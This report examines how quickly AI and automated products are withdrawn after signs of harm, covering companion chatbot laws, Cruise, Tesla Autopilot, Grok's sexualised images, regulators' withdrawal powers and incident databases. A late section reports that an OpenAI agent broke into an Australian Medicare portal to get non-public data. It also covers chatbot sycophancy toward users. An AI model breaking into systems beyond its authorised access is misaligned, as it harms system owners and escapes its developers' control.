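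Also on 14 October, the FTC reportedly sent demands for documents to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC uses such demands to investigate possible violations of the law, so they go further than the study of September 2025, thirteen months earlier. Neither the study nor the demands required a company to change its product.

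### New laws in California and New York

New York had a basic law on companion chatbots in force by November 2025. It required companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they were not talking to a person. California's first law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, and also requires companies to filter sexually explicit content for minors. The delay from Garcia's lawsuit to the first binding rules was about 13 months in New York and 14 in California.

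Both states have since gone further. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The law moves some of the burden of proof to the company, as a 1938 act of Congress did for new drugs, although passing an audit is not the same as getting permission to sell.

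A New York law signed on 28 October prohibits companion chatbots from a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour with users under 18. A chatbot may not flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it is a real person with emotions or opinions. The state's attorney general can sue companies that break these rules, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 26 months after Garcia sued.

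Congress has been slower. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the senators' bill on AI companions, the GUARD Act, in April 2026, but the full Senate had not yet voted on it in June.

OpenAI reversed its faulty update within days, while legislatures needed a year or more to act. This comparison makes the company look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI was undoing its own recent mistake at almost no cost. Companies also took months when changes were expensive or affected the basic product. Character.AI's restriction on under-18s took effect three weeks after New York's first law did.

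### Are legislators moving too fast?

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that states are rushing to legislate. Ambrose says that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and then copy measures that did not work for social media. In Ambrose's view, age checks for everyone inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal data, while bans cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose adds that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting rules.

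Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington State's chatbot law, has given the usual reply that she would prefer a national standard, but "lives are being lost, so we have to act". Taken literally, this assumes a causal link that nobody has established. A better argument would be that waiting for proof is also risky, because children will be harmed in the meantime if the link is real.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules. Ambrose recommends safeguards for conversations about suicide, better parental controls and more research. Legislators don't need strong evidence to make chatbots offer help to suicidal teenagers, because such a rule does little damage if chatbots turn out to be harmless. It is comparable to the warning label that phenylpropanolamine should have had while the Yale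 study was under way.

Keeping all under-18s away from chatbots is a more serious step, because some may be getting help they would not seek elsewhere. Ambrose's objection applies most strongly here, and to a lesser extent to New York's new law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, pointed out that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. A chatbot's praise for a pupil's essay, for example, could be flattery or ordinary teaching.

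Ambrose is less convincing in advising lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. OpenAI itself reversed an update because it considered excessive agreement harmful. A legislature can reasonably take seriously a danger that the maker has acknowledged, even though the reversal did not prove that sycophancy leads to suicide.

### Withdrawn, altered and still available

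| | Replika in Italy | Character.AI for under-18s | GPT-4o update | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | About January 2023: press reports | October 2024: Garcia lawsuit | April 2025: users' complaints | August 2025: Raine lawsuit |
| Recognition | None of injury; regulator accepted a risk in February 2023 | None | None of injury; OpenAI accepted the fault within days | None |
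| First action | 2 February 2023: Garante's order | November 2025: New York's first law | None | January 2026: California's first law |
| Withdrawal | By 3 March 2023, temporarily | 25 November 2025 | 28 to 29 April 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
| Signal-to-withdrawal delay | Weeks | 13 months | Days | Under 6 months |
| Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

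Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered one of these four withdrawals, Replika's, and later suspended the order. The companies chose to make the other three. Replika remains available to adults, with age checks that the Garante still considered deficient in April 2025. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for under-18s but still offers it to adults. OpenAI has withdrawn the faulty update and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It has also added parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers, who can still use ChatGPT.

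## Cruise, Tesla Autopilot and Grok: fast and slow action on AI products

It is hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Car crashes and fake sexual images leave clearer evidence, but authorities have not always acted on it quickly. California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis 22 days after one dragged a pedestrian. Federal officials got Tesla to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, more than seven years after the first known fatal US crash involving it. People used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The social network X, which hosts Grok, restricted the tool within weeks, but British and European regulators had not finished their investigations by December 2026.

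### Cruise and its permits

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. Motor Authority reported that the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and made the taxi pull over, as it was programmed to do after such collisions, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

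Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, and the two sides disagree about what the officials saw. The DMV said the video it was shown ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shared the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging to the officials.

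Cruise needed permits from the California DMV to run cars without a driver. On 24 October the DMV suspended the permits with immediate effect. State rules allow this whenever there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The department found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could get the permits back only by satisfying the department. The burden of proof was therefore on the company, as it is on a drug maker before approval.

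Cruise had five days to appeal the suspension, but two days after it was imposed, the company instead halted driverless service throughout the United States. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars to correct the fault. The driverless taxis never returned to service, and GM stopped funding the business in December 2024.

The crash exposed a specific fault, and every Cruise car ran the same software, so it was much stronger evidence than a single case report about a drug. One crash is still weak evidence on whether driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, and a human driver had caused the first impact. The public also lost little from the suspension. San Franciscans could still use ordinary taxis and driverless ones from a rival, Waymo, and Cruise could go on testing with a safety driver behind the wheel.

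There had been earlier warnings. A Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise then updated its software to detect emergency vehicles better, according to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023). The city had also asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to require proof of safety before letting driverless taxis expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The commission approved the expansion that August anyway. The suspension came about ten weeks after the fire engine collision.

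### Autopilot from 2015 to the recall

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, according to AP (2023). It combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla needed no permit to sell it, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, can require a recall only after finding that a car breaks a safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

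On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the highway. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, blamed the crash mainly on the truck driver's failure to give way and on Brown's inattention. But it also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods, and it recommended that carmakers find better ways to check that drivers were watching the road.

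NHTSA opened a new investigation on 13 August 2021 after 11 crashes with emergency vehicles that injured 17 people and killed one, autoevolution reported. The agency upgraded it to a full engineering analysis in June 2022. From 16 October to 4 December 2023, officials met Tesla to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and a remedy. Tesla agreed to a recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to a chronology published by AutoInformed. It filed the recall on 12 December, seven years and seven months after Brown's death.

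NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why the agency thought there was a defect. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people, all after the safety board's warning in 2017.

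In 109 of the frontal crashes, the staff could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react, in which time a car at 70 miles an hour travels more than 500 feet. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's test of attention, so the test was too easy.

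NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an outlier. Autopilot was easy to use in many settings, but its checks on the driver were weak. If a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas other systems allowed the correction and resumed afterwards. The agency thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

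### A recall that removed no cars

A car recall requires the manufacturer to fix a defect, and here the remedy was a software update that Tesla sent over the internet. Owners kept their cars and Autopilot. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) and removed none from the road. Recalls of physical goods, such as food, can recover a far smaller share.

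The update was supposed to make warnings more prominent and keep drivers more attentive. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons. Tesla had reported 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

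NHTSA also tested the cars. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera that watches the driver covered, the agency's staff were "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after the update. This is better evidence of a weak remedy than the 20 crashes are, although it covers only one situation.

The crash rates before and after the recall are not really comparable. NHTSA found 216 crashes of the three main kinds in the year to August 2023, about 17 a month. The later count was 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall, or four or five a month. The lower rate could reflect an improvement, but the update took time to reach the cars, some reports arrive late, and the later count was preliminary. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

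### Is driving with Autopilot safer?

Tesla has long argued that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on than with it off, and less often than the average American car. If so, a regulator that discouraged drivers from using Autopilot could cause more deaths than it prevented.

The comparison is difficult because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose cars crash once every three million miles on highways and once every million miles on city streets, whether or not Autopilot is on. Drivers would have four crashes in ten million miles with Autopilot if nine million of those miles were on highways, and eight crashes in ten million miles without it if only three million were. Autopilot would appear to halve the crash rate even though it had no effect.

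Tesla also misses many crashes. Its cars usually report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device goes off, and they need a working antenna and a mobile signal. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times safer than other cars, even if they were equally safe.

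Some of the bias in simple crash counts makes Tesla look worse than its rivals, because most other carmakers rely on customers to report crashes and so hear of fewer. NHTSA acknowledged that such counts were unreliable and relied instead on the details of each crash, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

That was a reasonable way to look for a defect, but it does not answer Tesla's argument. Autopilot could prevent more crashes than it causes and still cause some that better driver monitoring would prevent. Acetaminophen is also useful, but it still needed a liver warning. Tesla's argument would be a good reason not to ban Autopilot, but not a good reason to accept a weak check on whether drivers are watching the road.

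### Tesla in 2026

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a human supervisor. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another into 2.88 million cars over reports that the system ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 58 reports at that point, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In March 2026 it upgraded the poor-visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, 2026). The Autopilot case had reached that stage 18 months before its recall.

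Other inquiries end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Restricting the cars in 2022 would probably have brought little benefit.

Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new cars in the United States in January 2026 and offered buyers Full Self-Driving instead. Cars already on the road kept Autopilot. Tesla wanted more people to pay for the newer system, but it was also under pressure from the California DMV. A judge had found in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive, and the DMV had threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla needed that licence even though it needed no permit for Autopilot.

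### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of X, which Musk also owns, could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Journalists had got Grok to make sexualised images earlier in 2025, but the practice became widespread in the last week of December. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

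*Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* (Parkin, 2026) quotes a post about "lapses in safeguards" that Grok produced around the new year. This does not count as recognition, because a chatbot's output is not an admission by its maker. X at first threatened action against users who made illegal images. It then limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could. In mid-January it announced that it would prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Sky News, *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'*, 2026).

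Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesian officials could order internet providers to cut access without first proving a breach in court. Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards.

The restrictions did not fully work. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters journalists found that Grok still made sexualised images when they told it the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available on Grok.

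### The British and European investigations

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site, but the court must find this proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm.

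Ofcom first has to show that X broke a duty under the Online Safety Act. It must issue provisional findings, let X respond and then make a final decision. In October, nine months into the case, it had not yet issued provisional findings, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation. X corrected the fault at once, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content.

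In February Ofcom decided that xAI, the company that made the tool, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom can therefore pursue X for how it handled the images but cannot pursue xAI in this case.

European law had required a check before launch. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services and send a special report before introducing a feature with a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), where it wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" and exposed people to serious harm. Vergnolle found that X had produced three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This check was much weaker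 than a permit because the company carried it out itself and could leave out Grok. The Commission had announced no outcome by 3 December 2026.

The EU meanwhile passed a new ban. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market or use an AI system in the EU that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Eleven months is fast for legislation, and lawmakers saved time by adding the ban to a bill already under discussion, as Congress did with the check on new drugs after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

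Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the one it had. That is a fair criticism of Europe's handling of X, but the duty to assess risks applies to very large platforms, whereas the ban also covers small websites that exist only to undress people in photographs. Enforcing the ban will be difficult. In mid-2026 one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the arrangements were "not yet fully defined". When the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites of this kind were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

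### Why the speeds differed

| | Cruise | Autopilot | Grok's image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 2 October 2023 | May 2016 | December 2025 or earlier |
| Recognition | 24 October 2023: DMV finds the cars unsafe | September 2017: safety board faults the design | 26 January 2026: European Commission |
| First action | 24 October 2023: permits suspended | December 2023: recall | 10 January 2026: Indonesia's block |
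| Withdrawal | 26 October 2023 | January 2026, for new US cars only | None |
| Signal-to-withdrawal delay | 24 days | More than 9 years | Does not apply |
| Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | 2 days | More than 8 years | Does not apply |

The Cruise dates cover the dragging incident but not the earlier collisions. The length of the Autopilot delay depends mostly on which date is chosen for recognition of the harm. NHTSA reached its tentative conclusions only in autumn 2023, and the recall followed within about two months.

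The main reason the two car cases went differently is that Cruise needed a permit. The DMV could stop Cruise first and let the company prove its cars safe later, while NHTSA spent 26 months gathering evidence of a defect as people kept driving with Autopilot. The harm from Autopilot was also harder to assess. One video showed what the Cruise taxi had done wrong, but a driver who fails to brake in a Tesla might also have failed to brake in another car, so NHTSA needed to find a pattern across many crashes.

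Stopping Cruise affected one company's fleet, whereas switching off Autopilot would have taken a feature from two million owners and possibly made some of them less safe. A software change was a sensible compromise because it could reach nearly every car without taking any off the road. But it saved time only after officials and Tesla had agreed on a remedy, and it left NHTSA with the harder job of finding out whether drivers were paying more attention.

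The harm from Grok was visible without statistics, and a single company could restrict the tool for everyone. These two facts explain the speed of the first restrictions better than the regulators' powers do, because neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ordered X to change anything. Even a complete shutdown of Grok's image tool would have prevented only some of the harm, because people who want such images can go to other sites.

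## Powers to withdraw AI systems, and the record of reported incidents

California could stop Cruise's taxis immediately because the company needed permits to operate them. Most AI products don't need a permit, so an authority that wants to take a product off the market has to find another legal basis. This is hardest for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which a company can train once and build into many products.

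| Authority | Power over AI | Main limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities in the EU | Order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system | Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later |
| European Commission | Ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing | In force only since August 2026 |
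| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Seek orders against unfair or deceptive business practices | Must show unfairness or deception, not just danger |
| California and New York | Require incident reports from developers of the most advanced models | Their laws on these models provide for fines, not withdrawal |
| Chinese regulators | Order a company to suspend a generative AI service | The company must have refused to correct a violation, or the case must be serious |

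### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for systems and models. An AI system is a working product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. If a national authority has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it checks whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can take the system off its national market.

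The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and major disruption of critical infrastructure. They usually have 15 days from learning of an incident, or ten if someone died. They must report once they see a reasonable likelihood that their system was responsible. Under a similar rule, Thompson Medical would probably have had to send the FDA the stroke reports it kept in its files until 1991.

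Few such reports are likely before the end of 2027. The law that banned AI tools for undressing people in photographs also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Lawmakers did not postpone the reporting duty, but it covers only high-risk systems, and they did postpone the rules that define those systems. National authorities kept their power to order withdrawals, but they have fewer rules to enforce until the postponed requirements take effect.

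The EU did not postpone the duties it set for makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, as American law does when the FDA seeks a recall, but a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

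*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports about systems and reports about models go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Even after 2027, outsiders may be unable to count the incidents companies have reported.

### The United States and China

No American agency has a general power to order a dangerous AI model off the market. NHTSA can require car recalls and the FDA can order medical device recalls, but a general chatbot is neither. The Commerce Department can ban technology from foreign adversaries, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, but this power does not cover American models.

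The FTC has the broadest powers. It can act against companies that deceive consumers or cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Its settlements have sometimes removed AI from use. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC could in principle seek similar remedies for a general-purpose model, but it would have to prove its case against a company with the money to fight for years. State attorneys general face the same difficulty in their suits against OpenAI.

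California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both states can fine developers, but neither law provides for withdrawing a model. New York's separate law on children's companion chatbots could lead to a shutdown, but it does not cover models in general.

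Mengesha and colleagues criticise these two laws for applying to only a handful of developers and mostly to extreme events. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction outside the EU with AI-specific reporting duties. This leaves out some rules for particular products, such as California's requirement that companies testing driverless cars report collisions to the state.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If it finds the service has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. These powers are stronger than the American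 ones, but the reporting duty concerns illegal content rather than injuries.

### No permanent withdrawal so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have used any of these powers to withdraw a general-purpose model permanently. The nearest cases are temporary blocks on chatbots. In 2023, for example, after a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and gave it 20 days to report what it had done (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*). OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service about a month later, while maintaining that it complied with the law.

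The same authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in 2026. None of these orders removed the underlying model from use elsewhere. A full recall of DeepSeek's model would have been impossible because the company had published it for anyone to download and run.

### What the incident databases show

Withdrawals of narrower AI systems seem to be much more common. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. They selected these from 1,365 records by keeping those from 2020 to 2026 and removing cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes.

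Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers and regulators found the problem in 456 of the 480 incidents (95%). Companies found it through their own monitoring in only 24. About 276 of the incidents (57.5%) had some form of recall, suspension or removal on record. Mumtaz and colleagues found that these actions mostly came after harm and in response to outside pressure.

The researchers identified withdrawals by using software to search articles for words connected with recalls, suspensions and shutdowns, so the 57.5% is not the share of all harmful AI systems that companies withdraw. An article can mention a suspension that covers one city or lasts a day, or report that campaigners want a recall that never happens.

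A bigger problem is that journalists choose what to report. Suppose 1,000 AI systems cause harm and companies withdraw 100 of them. If the press covers 60% of the withdrawn systems but only 10% of the others, a database will contain 60 withdrawals and 90 other cases, and the withdrawal rate will appear to be 40% instead of 10%. The database could also understate the withdrawal rate, because it omits faulty systems that companies quietly remove before anyone else notices. For the same reason, the 95% figure probably understates how often companies find their own problems.

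The study also found that 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring, so a company that found its own problem was already more likely to pass. They also applied the Act's standards to incidents from before its monitoring rule took effect, so a failure in the study was not necessarily a breach of the law.

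Popchanovska and colleagues examined a larger and less selective set of records. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract and classify the responses. The model found responses in about 71% of the entries. The table shows how often the main types appeared in those entries, given as ranges because the figures differ between databases.

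| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction or removal of the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

An entry can appear in several rows. Restrictions and removals are less than half as common here as in the smaller study, even though the category is broad enough to include OpenAI's addition of break reminders to ChatGPT. If entries with no reported response are included, the share falls to 18% at most. One likely reason for the difference is that Mumtaz and colleagues searched all the reports on an incident, while Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per entry, usually the earliest available, and a withdrawal may come months later. The studies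 also selected and coded entries differently, which probably matters too.

The low figure for denial is also doubtful. Reporters can quote a company that rejects responsibility, but they seldom write about one that says nothing. Lawsuits are also more likely to be reported than engineering fixes, which companies may never announce. The classification seems reasonably consistent. On a sample of 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two human reviewers more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the study recorded announced responses without checking whether anyone had carried them out.

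Neither study measured a delay. That would require the dates of the first report, of recognition and of the withdrawal, whereas a keyword shows at most that a withdrawal happened. The dates in the databases can also be far from the events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles. Cruise stopped its driverless service 24 days after the dragging incident, and a dating error of 170 days would make a delay that short impossible to measure.

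### More harm or more use?

The number of reported AI incidents may be growing because people are using AI more or because journalists are paying more attention, so the growth alone does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The formula for excess cases of harm from a medicine separates the number of users from the risk to each one, and two proposals from 2026 are attempts to do the same for AI.

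Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
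| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times as high |

By this estimate, conversations became less likely to be harmful, but the total number of harmful ones grew. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period, from two to 12, which would have suggested that harm was growing much faster than estimated.

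The estimate is rough because it relies on OpenAI's figures for how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond, and assumes that other companies' chatbots are similar. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may be worse. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put the probability at about 59% that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. They measured bad replies, not injuries, so the result cannot show whether chatbots caused more or fewer suicides.

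Abraham and colleagues borrow from how health agencies track epidemics. They adjust incident counts for late reporting, media attention and the amount of use, such as miles driven. An expert panel then places each type of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. The researchers also tried using statistical models to choose the phase, but found them inadequate even for autonomous vehicles, for which California publishes unusually good data. Expert judgement may be the best option for now, but it leaves room for companies and regulators to disagree, as they did for decades over medicines.

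### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long a harm can go unreported even when the company has complete records. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline comes mainly from documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

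| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

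*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that neither was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The known harm was therefore small, but a more harmful breach could have stayed hidden for just as long.

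Under the definitions used for medicines, recognition came before the first signal. OpenAI had accepted by 12 August that its agent was responsible, but no authority received a report until 10 September. OpenAI sent that report to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier. A 15-day limit would have saved two weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because it found the breach only through a later review of billions of test and training runs. California's law would probably not have required a report, since most of its categories of incident involve death or injury. A power to withdraw products would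 also have been of little use, because the agent was not on sale.

OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response. The government ordered a rapid review covering its own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C). On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026).

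Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to report or refused independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. It was still unclear whether OpenAI had broken any existing Australian law.

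The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Under the published recommendations, officials would consider reporting deadlines, but the recommendations create no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). In December 2026, almost six months after the breach, they did not require an AI company to report a similar one.

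## What shortened or lengthened the delay, and what that implies for AI

Late reporting is only one cause of delay. In most of the slow cases, officials had reports of harm for years before the product left the market. The table lists products from the shortest delay between signal and withdrawal to the longest, followed by two that are still available.

| Product | First signal | Recognition | First action | Withdrawal | Signal-to-withdrawal delay | Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | Who acted |
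|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | None of injury | None | 28 to 29 April 2025 | Days | Does not apply | OpenAI |
| Cruise driverless taxis | 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 24 days | 2 days | California DMV, then Cruise |
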